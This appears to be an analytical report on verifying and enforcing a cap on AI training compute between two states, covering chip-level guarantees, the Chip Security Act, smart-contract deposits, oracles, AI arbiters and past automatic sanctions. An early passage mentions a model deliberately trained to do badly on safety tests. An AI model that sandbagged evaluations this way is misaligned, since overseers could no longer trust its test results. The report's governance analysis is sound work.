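Even a perfect guarantee processor measures only the computation. Suppose two groups use the same model to look for weaknesses in a bank's software, one hired by the bank to fix them and the other intending to rob it. Their chips may perform exactly the same operations on the same data, since the groups differ in what they do with the results. Aarne and Petrie give this as a reason why a ruleset that chips enforce entirely on their own may not be feasible, because someone would have to write a program that could decide, from technical information alone, whether any possible computation was dangerous.

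The rules would also have to describe technology that its own developers don't yet fully understand. A rule can instead use a measurable stand-in for danger, such as the number of operations or the score on a safety test, but these measures can be too strict or too lax. A compute threshold blocks a large but harmless scientific model and permits a small model trained for a dangerous purpose. A developer might also deliberately train a model to do badly on a safety test, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls making tests resistant to this a very difficult and still open problem.

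The cap between A and B avoids most of this trouble because it limits a quantity, not a purpose. It still needs careful definitions. If A trains a model for 20 days, saves it, and resumes training a month later under another name, the chips must add the two periods together, or A could exceed the cap by splitting the training into parts. A counter can in principle do this. A promise by A not to use its models for cyberattacks would be much harder to enforce with a chip.

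### Should the chips verify or block?

A and B could use FlexHEG only to prove compliance to each other, or they could also load a ruleset that blocks forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie see good reasons for each choice.

A ruleset's main advantage is that it lasts, so it could ease the commitment problem that Powell traced to shifts in power. Suppose B has the stronger army today but is falling behind in AI. A ruleset that nobody can change without B's signature would give B a say in how A uses AI for as long as A depends on locked chips.

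A ruleset also makes a sudden collapse of the agreement less likely. If A and B only verify compliance, one side's withdrawal frees both to rush into everything the agreement prohibited. A mature ruleset might also let governments leave most AI chips untracked, because the chips would enforce the rules wherever they were. That would spare companies and private users a good deal of intrusion.

Verification is much simpler than a ruleset. A and B would need to equip only a significant fraction of their data-centre chips for it, whereas a ruleset has to be on all or most of them. People can judge the evidence, so nobody has to write a program in advance that recognises every dangerous computation. Verification also avoids the danger that one side's chips stay locked while the other side has secretly unlocked its own. Aarne and Petrie think this danger alone could make a ruleset unacceptable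 to many important states.

The same defect is worse when each side signs the other's licences. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the licence requirement could let the other side's licences lapse, and would then be the only one with working chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise: the ruleset prohibits a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright, and states verify the rest by sharing the results of safety and capability tests. For A and B, this would mean locking the chips against training runs far above the cap and relying on proof and retaliation for runs closer to it. The lock would then cover the breaches for which retaliation would come too late. One side might still secretly defeat the lock, so each would still need inspectors in the other's data centres.

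### What exists and what needs new chips

Some of the technology needed for this is already in use. Many devices accept firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware, only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. Some AI chips also support confidential computing, which encrypts data in the hardware and can prove some facts about how the chip is configured. As of April 2025, this didn't yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, though Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, had suggested that its next generation would support them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only location checks are feasible in the near future at relatively low cost.

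Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the FlexHEG functions:

| Method | Speed | Chips already sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Among the fastest | Can receive it | Owners can easily modify or replace it |
| Firmware | Among the fastest | Some may be able to receive it | It relies on the limited security already in the device |
| Retrofitted parts | Faster than redesigning the chip | Can receive them | An attacker can separate them from the chip more easily |
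| Parts built into new chips | Slowest | Cannot receive them | They need years of preparation and the manufacturer's help |

The last method offers the best security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the parts to all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Old chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data collected by Epoch AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start serious work. If they started in January 2027, locked chips would replace unlocked ones in advanced AI development between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing as fast as it has recently. If it grows more slowly, the old chips would stay useful for longer.

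Petrie and Aarne aim for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and may still be using the same hardware for AI development after that. Each year of delay therefore adds more unlocked chips that A and B would have to deal with in some other way.

Existing chips could be retrofitted. An engineer could replace the network card that connects a chip to the others with one that also acts as a guarantee processor. Because the data travels through that card, it would be well placed to measure and block work. Petrie and Aarne think third parties might be able to do this without the chip designer. A firmware update could instead make existing chips require periodic authorisation. Either way, someone has to install the change on every chip, and a state planning to cheat would leave some out. Petrie and Aarne would require states to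 register the chips that have no lock, and they think most consumer graphics chips could be exempt.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version of the design is technically feasible, but predicts that early versions will compromise on security and on how sophisticated their rules can be. A and B could therefore have location checks and perhaps simple licences fairly soon, but would probably have to wait until the 2030s before most of their advanced chips had strong built-in locks.

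### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to adopting a law on the least ambitious of these mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is meant to catch advanced chips that smugglers divert to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler with advance notice could move chips back in time for the count.

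The Act requires evidence of where a chip is but doesn't require anyone to disable it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft it examined contained no language suggesting a mandatory kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a feasibility study. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, who now co-sponsors the Act, was planning a bill that would also prevent chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed.

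The committee's text also covers only chips in foreign countries. An agreement like the one between A and B would need the same mechanism on American chips in American data centres, and the Act gives a rival no way to check them. China's government denounced the American restrictions as a threat to global supply chains in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

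The three measures now seem likely to become law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include them in the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal says the Act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department might accept inventory software even though CSET's researchers found it insecure.

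The chip industry has opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have argued that the technology needs years of further review and should be "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, answers that nobody can validate a technology at that scale before deploying it, and that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who uses or controls it, a problem that better tracking would not solve. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

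Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster added that they "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster is a co-sponsor recalling private conversations, so his account would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's actions have since supported it.

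On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses signal delay and other server data to assess whether they are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although a system that works with cooperative customers may still fail against determined smugglers. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin.

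## How does a programmed penalty learn that a rule was broken?

The guarantee processor in a FlexHEG device measures the computation it has to check, but a program that holds A's deposit can't measure anything outside the computers it runs on. The program therefore depends on data that somebody sends it.

In *Smart Contracts* (1996), the computer scientist Nick Szabo defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, along with the protocols the parties use to carry them out. His example of a primitive ancestor is the vending machine, which takes a buyer's coins and releases the product and change. The buyer and seller don't need to trust each other or rely on a court. This works partly because the machine can detect the only fact that matters, whether someone has put in enough money. It also works because, as Szabo notes, breaking in should cost more than the till holds.

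Szabo wanted to build contract terms into any valuable property that computers control. A car lender, for instance, could prevent a car from running when the borrower misses a payment. Szabo set aside attackers willing to sacrifice substantial resources, such as armies, because ordinary contracts seldom face them. But a contract between A and B would face them. If a program held a deposit of $22.2 billion, as in the earlier example, breaking it would have to cost more than the deposit, and a state might pay even more to escape its obligations.

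### How a program holds and pays a deposit

A blockchain's ledger records who owns what. To make a payment, an owner signs an instruction with a private key. The computers in the network check that the signature is the owner's and that the owner hasn't already spent the money, and then record the new ownership in the next block of transactions.

A smart contract has its own account on the ledger, and only its code can move the money in that account. Once A has paid in a deposit, it can't take the money back unless the code allows it, because every computer in the network would reject the instruction. Someone, usually a party that stands to gain, triggers a payment by sending the program a message. Each computer then runs the same code on the same data, gets the same result and updates its copy of the ledger. The network runs faulty code just as reliably. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in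 the code of The DAO, a fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to drain much of its investors' money.

For the cap between A and B, the program might look like this:

```
1  take a deposit of $22.2 billion from A and from B
2  at the end of each year:
3      for each party:
4          operations = size of its largest training run    <-- OUTSIDE FACT
5          if operations > 10^26:
6              pay its deposit to the agreed recipient
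7          otherwise:
8              keep its deposit for another year
```

Apart from line 4, the program only has to keep time, compare two numbers and move money within the ledger. Nothing on the ledger records what A's data centres did, so the programmer has to replace line 4 with something the program can read, such as the figure in the latest message signed with the inspectors' private key. The program can check that the signature is genuine, but not that the figure is true. The contract would therefore penalise A whenever the inspectors reported a breach, whether or not A had committed one.

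### Slashing on Ethereum

The most successful programmed penalty protects the Ethereum ledger itself. Under Ethereum's proof-of-stake system, participants called validators each deposit at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. They take turns proposing blocks and vote on which blocks belong in the ledger, signing every vote with a private key. A dishonest validator might vote for two conflicting versions of the ledger, one in which it has paid a car dealer and another in which it still has the money.

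If a validator contradicts something it signed, Ethereum "slashes" it, taking some or all of its deposit and expelling it. eth2book's *Slashing* lists the offences. A validator must not propose two different blocks for the same position, or sign two different votes for the same checkpoint (a regular milestone in the ledger). Each vote also links an earlier checkpoint to a later one, and a validator must not sign a vote whose two checkpoints enclose those of another of its votes.

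The proof is the two contradictory messages the validator signed. Suppose a validator votes for block X at a checkpoint and then for block Y at the same checkpoint. Anyone who has kept copies of both votes can send them to the validator whose turn it is to propose the next block. That validator includes the pair in the block, and the other computers check that the same key signed both votes and that the votes conflict, so they don't have to trust whoever reported them.

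The penalty has two main parts, which Ethereum's *Electra* specification defines. Let B be the offender's deposit and T the total deposits of all active validators. Let S be the total deposits of all validators slashed within about 18 days before or after the offence. The offender loses B/4,096 immediately and, about 18 days later, loses a further

B × min(1, 3S/T)

An offending validator also loses about 0.05 ETH for missing its duties while it waits to leave, according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. A validator with 32 ETH that offends alone loses about 0.06 ETH in total. If validators holding 5% of all deposits offend in the same period, the second penalty takes 15% of each offender's deposit, or 4.8 ETH from a validator with 32 ETH. If they hold a third of all deposits, it takes their entire deposits.

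The maximum is set at one third because of how Ethereum finalizes blocks. It treats a block as final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Two conflicting blocks can both reach two-thirds only if validators with at least a third of the deposits vote for both. If that happens, those validators together lose at least a third of all the money deposited.

Ethereum's developers originally set the first penalty at 1/128 of the deposit, then raised it to 1/64 and later to 1/32. The Electra upgrade raised the maximum deposit that counts for one validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH, so a penalty of 1/32 would have cost the largest validators 64 ETH for a single mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) had proposed a fixed first penalty, or one that grew more slowly than the deposit. The developers kept the penalty proportional but cut it to 1/4,096,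 which is 0.5 ETH for the largest validators.

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr. They ran on SSV, a system that splits each validator's work among several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributes the slashings to a maintenance mistake in which Ankr ran a second copy of the validators outside SSV with the same keys. The two copies signed conflicting votes. SSV had an interest in blaming someone else, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error rather than faulty software. Ethereum applied the penalty before anyone had confirmed the cause. SSV's monitors detected the slashings at 13:17, and Ankr confirmed the cause at 15:44.

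The mistake cost one of the validators, which had 2,020 ETH at stake, about 0.3 ETH, or $1,300, according to cryptonewz (2025). The formula gives a first penalty of 0.49 ETH, but even that is only about $2,100 on a deposit worth nearly $9 million.

According to eth2book, operators appear to have caused nearly all slashings by running the same keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid interruptions. The one known exception was an attack on a relay, a service that supplies validators with ready-made blocks. Rated's *Slashings* counts 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, with at most 77 in any one incident, while cryptonewz put the number of active validators at over 1.2 million. This record is consistent with strong deterrence, but it would look much the same if few people had ever wanted to attack Ethereum.

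Szabo thought that a contract might be able to distinguish deliberate breaches from honest mistakes. Ethereum does not make this distinction. It uses the total deposits of the validators that offend at about the same time as a rough measure of the danger, so a validator loses little for an isolated mistake but much more for taking part in a coordinated attack.

Slashing works because signing the messages is itself the offence. The program can check the signatures directly, so it doesn't need a report about the outside world. Rewarding an accuser is also safer here than paying A's forfeited gold to B, because nobody can fabricate the proof without the accused validator's private key. Ethereum pays the validator that includes the proof a reward as large as the first penalty.

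A and B could put some of their promises in this form. Suppose A has to publish a signed monthly total of the operations at each registered data centre, and the chips there sign their own records. If the chips' records for March add up to more than the total A published, the program could detect the contradiction and take A's deposit. But it would not penalise A if the total and the records were false but consistent, or if A used an unregistered data centre, which would produce no signed records.

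### The oracle problem

Most of the facts A and B want to know leave no such contradiction. The economist Joshua Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, points out that code can spell out a contract's conditions but can't determine whether the events they refer to have happened. A blockchain can show that someone recorded a statement at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may have been false from the start. Programmers call this the oracle problem. His example is a contract that pays out if it rains in a certain place next Thursday. A weather station could supply the answer, but then anyone who poured water into its rain gauge could trigger the payment.

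Gans also models how the cost of establishing facts limits what people can agree on. Applied to the cap, the model works as follows. B can pay to check whether A has complied, and does so with probability p. If B checks, A must either spend z on evidence that would convince a third party or lose its deposit D. Let g be what A gives up by keeping to the cap. An honest A expects to pay g + pz, and a cheating A expects to pay pD. A will therefore comply if

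p(D − z) > g

Suppose the deposit D is $22.2 billion, complying costs A $10 billion (g), and proving compliance costs A $2.2 billion (z). B then has to check slightly more than half the time to keep A from cheating. If z is more than $12.2 billion, A will cheat even if B always checks, because complying and proving it would cost more than losing the deposit. That could happen if A had to open its most secret data centres to convince an arbitrator. Gans notes that digital technology often makes it cheaper for the parties to check on each other but can make it harder to convince an outsider, because digital records are easier to alter. A blockchain prevents alterations only after someone has entered the record.

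### Two disputed votes on Polymarket

Polymarket, a betting platform that runs on a blockchain, has to solve the oracle problem for every bet. A program holds the money, and an oracle called UMA supplies the results. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond, which cryptonewz (2025) gives as $750. Others can then challenge the proposal with a bond of their own, within a period that Fortune (2024) gave as two hours. If nobody challenges it, the program accepts the result and pays the winners. If someone does, the result is decided by a vote among holders of UMA tokens, which are digital assets that anyone can buy. Those with more tokens have more votes.

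The system can handle large sums when the facts are public and clear. Polymarket's $3.6 billion market on the 2024 US presidential election paid out on the day news outlets called the result. The system has worked less well when the facts were in doubt.

In March 2025, Polymarket users had about $7 million at stake on whether President Trump would secure a minerals deal with Ukraine by the end of the month. UMA's token holders upheld a proposed result of "yes" after someone challenged it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that Polymarket finalised this result on 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal. Polymarket admitted that the market had closed too soon, but it denied that this was a "market failure" and refused to give refunds.

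Many users blamed a single large token holder. ForkLog relays posts on X alleging that this holder cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. If so, the holder had great influence but still needed at least another 25% of the votes to win. Some of the voters who provided them may have bet on the result, since token holders can bet on a question and then vote on the answer.

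A larger dispute that summer was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. At a NATO summit in June he appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Polymarket users had traded more than $200 million on the question. UMA's token holders voted "no" in July, and users who had bet on "yes" lost their money.

Everyone could see the photographs of Zelensky, so the voters disagreed only about what counts as a suit. A and B could have a similar dispute, with far more money at stake, over whether two periods of training belong to the same run, even if both accepted every figure from the data centres. Szabo's rule about the till also applies to an oracle, so controlling the vote has to cost more than a dishonest result is worth. If A's $22.2 billion deposit depended on a token vote, A could quietly buy tokens for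 years before it broke the cap.

### Juries and AI arbiters

Instead of letting anyone buy a vote, A and B could appoint a jury. If five jurors each reach the right answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if A and B each appoint two jurors who always side with their own governments, the fifth juror decides every dispute and is the only one worth bribing. Even without bribery, the jury is then right only 80% of the time. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague has three neutral members alongside three from each country, which makes it less exposed to this problem.

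A and B could make bribery harder by drawing the jurors at random from a large pool after a dispute begins. But the jurors would need to see evidence from A's data centres, and A is unlikely to show its most valuable secrets to strangers.

An AI system might be able to examine such evidence without passing it on. Forethought suggests that the parties to a private deal could choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree in advance on the date and wording of the question, and on tests of fairness and rigour that the model must pass. The model could decide for either side or cancel the deal. Forethought argues that the model would have no personal ties to the parties, that its biases might be easier to audit than a human's, and that it could build a reputation by answering many similar questions fairly.

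For the cap, an AI arbiter could read A's records inside a sealed facility and tell B only whether A had complied. This would lower z in Gans's model, because A could prove its innocence without revealing its secrets. The arbiter could also apply the same definition of a training run to both sides.

But an AI arbiter depends on its evidence. If A deletes the records of a secret run, the model will find nothing, however well it reasons. A could also obtain a copy of the model and test thousands of false records on it until it accepted some, which would be much harder to do with a human juror. Forethought acknowledges that the choice of model and question would have to be negotiated, and warns that monitoring and enforcement for early deals between great powers would be relatively untested. Rivals would have particular trouble agreeing on a model, since each would suspect that the other's developers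 had hidden a bias in theirs. They could require two models, one from each side, to agree, but would then need another way to settle cases in which the models disagreed.

### Why one alarm is not enough

Even an honest and accurate oracle can lead a program to penalise mostly innocent parties if breaches are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 facilities, one of which is in breach, with a test that detects 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of honest facilities. The test will almost certainly flag the guilty facility, along with about 10 of the 999 honest ones, so each alarm has only about a 9% chance of being right.

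This happens because compliant facilities far outnumber those in breach. If half of the 1,000 facilities were in breach, the same test would raise about 500 alarms, and 99% of them would be true. As the agreement prevents more breaches, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

If each facility had its own deposit, an automatic penalty would still deter cheating, because a cheat would be 99 times as likely to be punished as an honest operator. But it would be very unfair to the ten or so honest operators who lost their deposits each time. Governments have already harmed many innocent people by automatically sending repayment demands based on a single mismatch in their records.

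The penalty is a weak deterrent if a state stakes one deposit on all its facilities. Suppose A has 500 facilities, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and loses its deposit if any of them raises an alarm. Even if A complies at all 500, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A would lose its deposit almost every time whether it cheated or not, so it would have little reason to comply. By the earlier formula, D > g/(p − e), the deposit would have to exceed $1.5 trillion to deter a gain of $10 billion.

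Additional tests help greatly if their errors are independent. The table assumes that each test is as accurate as the first and the program takes the deposit only if every test flags the same facility.

| Tests that must agree | Breaches caught | False findings among 999 honest facilities | Chance that a finding is true | Chance that A loses its deposit with 500 honest facilities | Minimum deposit |
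|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 10 | 9% | 99.3% | $1.5 trillion |
| 2 | 98% | 0.1 | 91% | 4.9% | $10.7 billion |
| 3 | 97% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.05% | $10.3 billion |

The second test makes most of the difference. It catches slightly fewer breaches, but reduces the minimum deposit by more than 99%.

Real tests are seldom fully independent. A large weather simulation might use as much electricity as a training run and keep the chips similarly busy, so it could cause false alarms from both a power meter and a chip monitor. If half of the first test's false alarms had causes that also triggered the second, about five honest facilities would fail both tests, and only 16% of the findings would be true. A and B should therefore choose tests that fail for different reasons. A power meter and an inspector who examines the program would make a better pair than two power meters from the same manufacturer.

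Requiring every test to indicate a breach also makes cheating easier, because a cheat has to defeat only one of them. If any two of three tests were enough, A would have to defeat at least two. With independent tests of the same accuracy, this rule would catch 99.97% of breaches and produce 0.3 false findings among the honest facilities, so about 77% of findings would be true.

A single alarm should therefore start an investigation, and the program should take the deposit only after further evidence confirms the breach. Until then, it could freeze the deposit while the inspectors visit the facility and examine what its chips were running. The freeze would do little harm to an honest A because A had no plans to withdraw the money that week.

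The investigation has to finish before the breach does its damage. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take 29 days to reach the cap, so a ten-day inspection could still finish in time if the alarm came early. A million chips would reach it in three days, so A and B might have to let a single alarm pause the computation and accept that about ten in eleven pauses would interrupt honest work.

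## Have automatic sanctions between governments worked?

Governments can make a sanction automatic without sensors or code, by changing a voting rule. Normally a sanction begins only if enough governments vote for it, so the target's supporters can block it by voting no. Under a reversed rule, the sanction begins unless the target's supporters gather enough votes to stop it.

The UN Security Council adopted such a rule for Iran, and the European Union has one for governments that borrow too much. Members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, instead fixed the size of the penalty in advance so that nobody could bargain over it after a breach.

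### Iran and the reverse veto

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from UN, American and European sanctions. The other parties to the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The deal had a commitment problem, because once the Security Council had lifted its sanctions, Iran could exceed the limits and hope that Russia or China would veto any new ones.

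Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, dealt with this by changing what the Council would vote on. Any participant could notify the Council if it believed another had committed "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and if it didn't, the old sanctions came back. Each permanent member could veto that resolution, so France or the United Kingdom alone could restore the sanctions. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". If no member proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to, so members couldn't stall by not proposing one.

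Only the steps after the notification were automatic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found from July 2019 that Iran was exceeding some of the deal's limits, a year after the United States left the deal and moved to reimpose its own sanctions. The European participants waited another six years before they used the mechanism, which diplomats call "snapback".

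The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant in the nuclear deal and so gave it a "fixed right" to do this, even after it had left the deal. The other participants and the Security Council's president disagreed. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not proceed while the matter was uncertain, and the next American administration dropped the claim. The resolution did not specify who would judge whether a notification was valid, so in practice the UN officials who publish the sanctions lists had to decide, as an oracle does in a smart contract.

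France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deadline to April 2026 and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (midnight GMT).

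A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the relief would have ended even if nobody had held a veto. The reversed rule still decided the outcome, because under the ordinary procedure Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to restore the sanctions, even if the same nine governments had voted for it.

### What happened to the restored sanctions

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the snapback had no legal effect. They argued in a joint letter of October 2025 that the E3 had stopped keeping their own side of the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. Sedehi explains that a complaint goes through a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board before it reaches the Council, and that these steps can take 50 days. The E3 say they started the procedure in January 2020, according to a United Nations report (2025). Sedehi answers that the commission never met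 on the complaint, and that the E3 had once criticised Iran for skipping the same procedure.

The E3's reading is the plainer one, since the snapback paragraph of Resolution 2231 mentions only a notification and a vote, but no court has settled the matter. UN officials accepted the E3's notification, unlike the American one, and updated the sanctions committee's website to show the measures as restored. Russia asked them to remove the announcement.

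The reverse veto covered only one vote, and Russia and China could still block the many later decisions needed to supervise the sanctions. The committee in charge consists of all the Council's members and works by consensus. In April 2026 the two governments apparently opposed updates to the list of sanctioned people and companies, and rejected the candidates for a panel of experts that would investigate violations, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee still had no chair in September. The dispute also delayed the Council's other work. By August its members had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who would lead their committees in 2026. Massoud (2026) gives the background in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security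 Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

The return of the sanctions also restored the expert panel's mandate, but only for a year. Eleven Security Council members voted to renew it on 17 September 2026, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The panel had never begun work. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, explains that the Council has to appoint its members by consensus. The United States has since called for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

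Individual governments have to apply the sanctions because the UN has no customs officers or bank regulators. Member states must bring their own laws into line, as the Australian broadcaster SBS noted. Many Western states did so quickly. The EU and the United Kingdom also brought back their own sanctions that they had eased under the deal, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025). By 2 October 2025, the United Kingdom had added 114 names to its list (HFW's *Re-imposition of UN sanctions on Iran*).

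Turkey is a better test because it had more to lose. It froze the assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Bank Sepah and others, although its trade with Iran was worth about $16 billion that year, according to WorldECR (2025). France told the Council in March 2026 that states from many regional groups had begun sending the committee the notices and exemption requests that the sanctions require. At the same meeting, the United States accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters that year in breach of the restored arms embargo (UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026)). Both governments were arguing for their own positions, and without an expert panel there is no impartial count of which states comply.

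The extra economic damage was probably modest. The law firm Debevoise, in *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025), expected relatively little practical effect on international business. American sanctions had already driven away most of the Western companies that might have obeyed UN sanctions. The shock to confidence was larger, and Iran's currency fell to a record low, according to NIAC's *UN Snapback Sanctions on Iran Now in Effect, Risks of War Rising*.

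Iran did not return to the deal's limits after the snapback. It ended the extra transparency measures it had accepted under the deal, and some officials suggested leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026)). Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, last estimated at 440.9 kilograms, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A second, larger war began in February 2026. Because the snapback fell between the two wars, nobody can say how Iran would have responded to the sanctions alone.

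### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol gave each participating industrialised country an allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for the five years from 2008 to 2012. After experts reviewed the final figures, a country that was over its limit had 100 days to buy allowances or credits from others. If it was still over, the ten-member Enforcement Branch would deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. The country would also have to submit a plan for getting back within its limit, and would lose the right to sell allowances.

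The extra 30% works like interest of about 5.4% a year on a five-year loan. Suppose a country may emit 500 million tonnes a year and emits 600 million. After five years it is 500 million tonnes over its limit and owes 650 million. If its allowance for the next five years is again 2,500 million tonnes, it can emit only 1,850 million, or 370 million a year, when it has already failed to get down to 500 million.

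If a country failed again, the only penalty was a larger debt carried into the period after that. Governments also negotiated their own allowances for each new period, so a country in debt could press for a larger one to offset the deduction, or refuse to accept a new limit.

The Kyoto Protocol's Enforcement Branch still had to find a breach, but after that the penalty was hard to stop. A country could appeal to a meeting of all the parties only on the ground that the procedure had been unfair, and the meeting needed a three-quarters majority to override the decision. There was some doubt about whether the penalty was legally binding, because the Protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences and the parties never adopted one.

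Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Its allowance came to about 560 million tonnes a year, and it emitted about 700 million. Over the period the excess was roughly 700 million tonnes, so the deduction would have been more than 900 million. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Protocol, and put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave the required year's notice and left without penalty on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the period ended and well before the Enforcement Branch could have ruled on the final figures.

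The 1.3 rule probably did not cause Canada to withdraw by itself, but it gave Canada no reason to stay. The Canadian government had said years earlier that it could not meet its target, and it objected that the Protocol did not limit the emissions of the United States or China. Japan, Russia and New Zealand instead remained members but took no limit for the second period, so the Enforcement Branch would have had nothing to deduct from.

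The 36 other countries with limits that stayed in for the whole first period all complied, nine of them with the help of credits they bought. This is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because many of them could meet their limits easily. The collapse of industry in Eastern Europe after 1990 had cut emissions there far below the limits, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere.

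A more modest sanction, suspension from emissions trading, has a better record. The Enforcement Branch could impose it on a country whose emissions accounts were unreliable. It suspended Greece in April 2008, and Greece fixed its accounts and regained its trading rights in November. Bulgaria went through the same process in 2010 and 2011. The Branch could suspend a country at once, without its cooperation, and the country could end the suspension by fixing its accounts. Cutting a country's emissions by a fifth is much harder, so these cases don't prove that a suspension would have kept Canada within its limit.

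### The European Union's deficit fines

EU governments are supposed to keep their yearly budget deficits below 3% of GDP. When one doesn't, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can start an excessive deficit procedure. The member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, set a deadline for correcting the deficit and can eventually fine a euro country that takes no effective action.

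At first, every step of the EU's procedure against excessive deficits needed a qualified majority of ministers in favour. In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to tighten the procedures against France and Germany, and they refused. In 2011, after the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU reversed the final vote, so that a fine takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days. The Commission has 20 days to recommend the fine, which the 2011 rules set at 0.2% of GDP, once the ministers have found that a euro country took no effective action.

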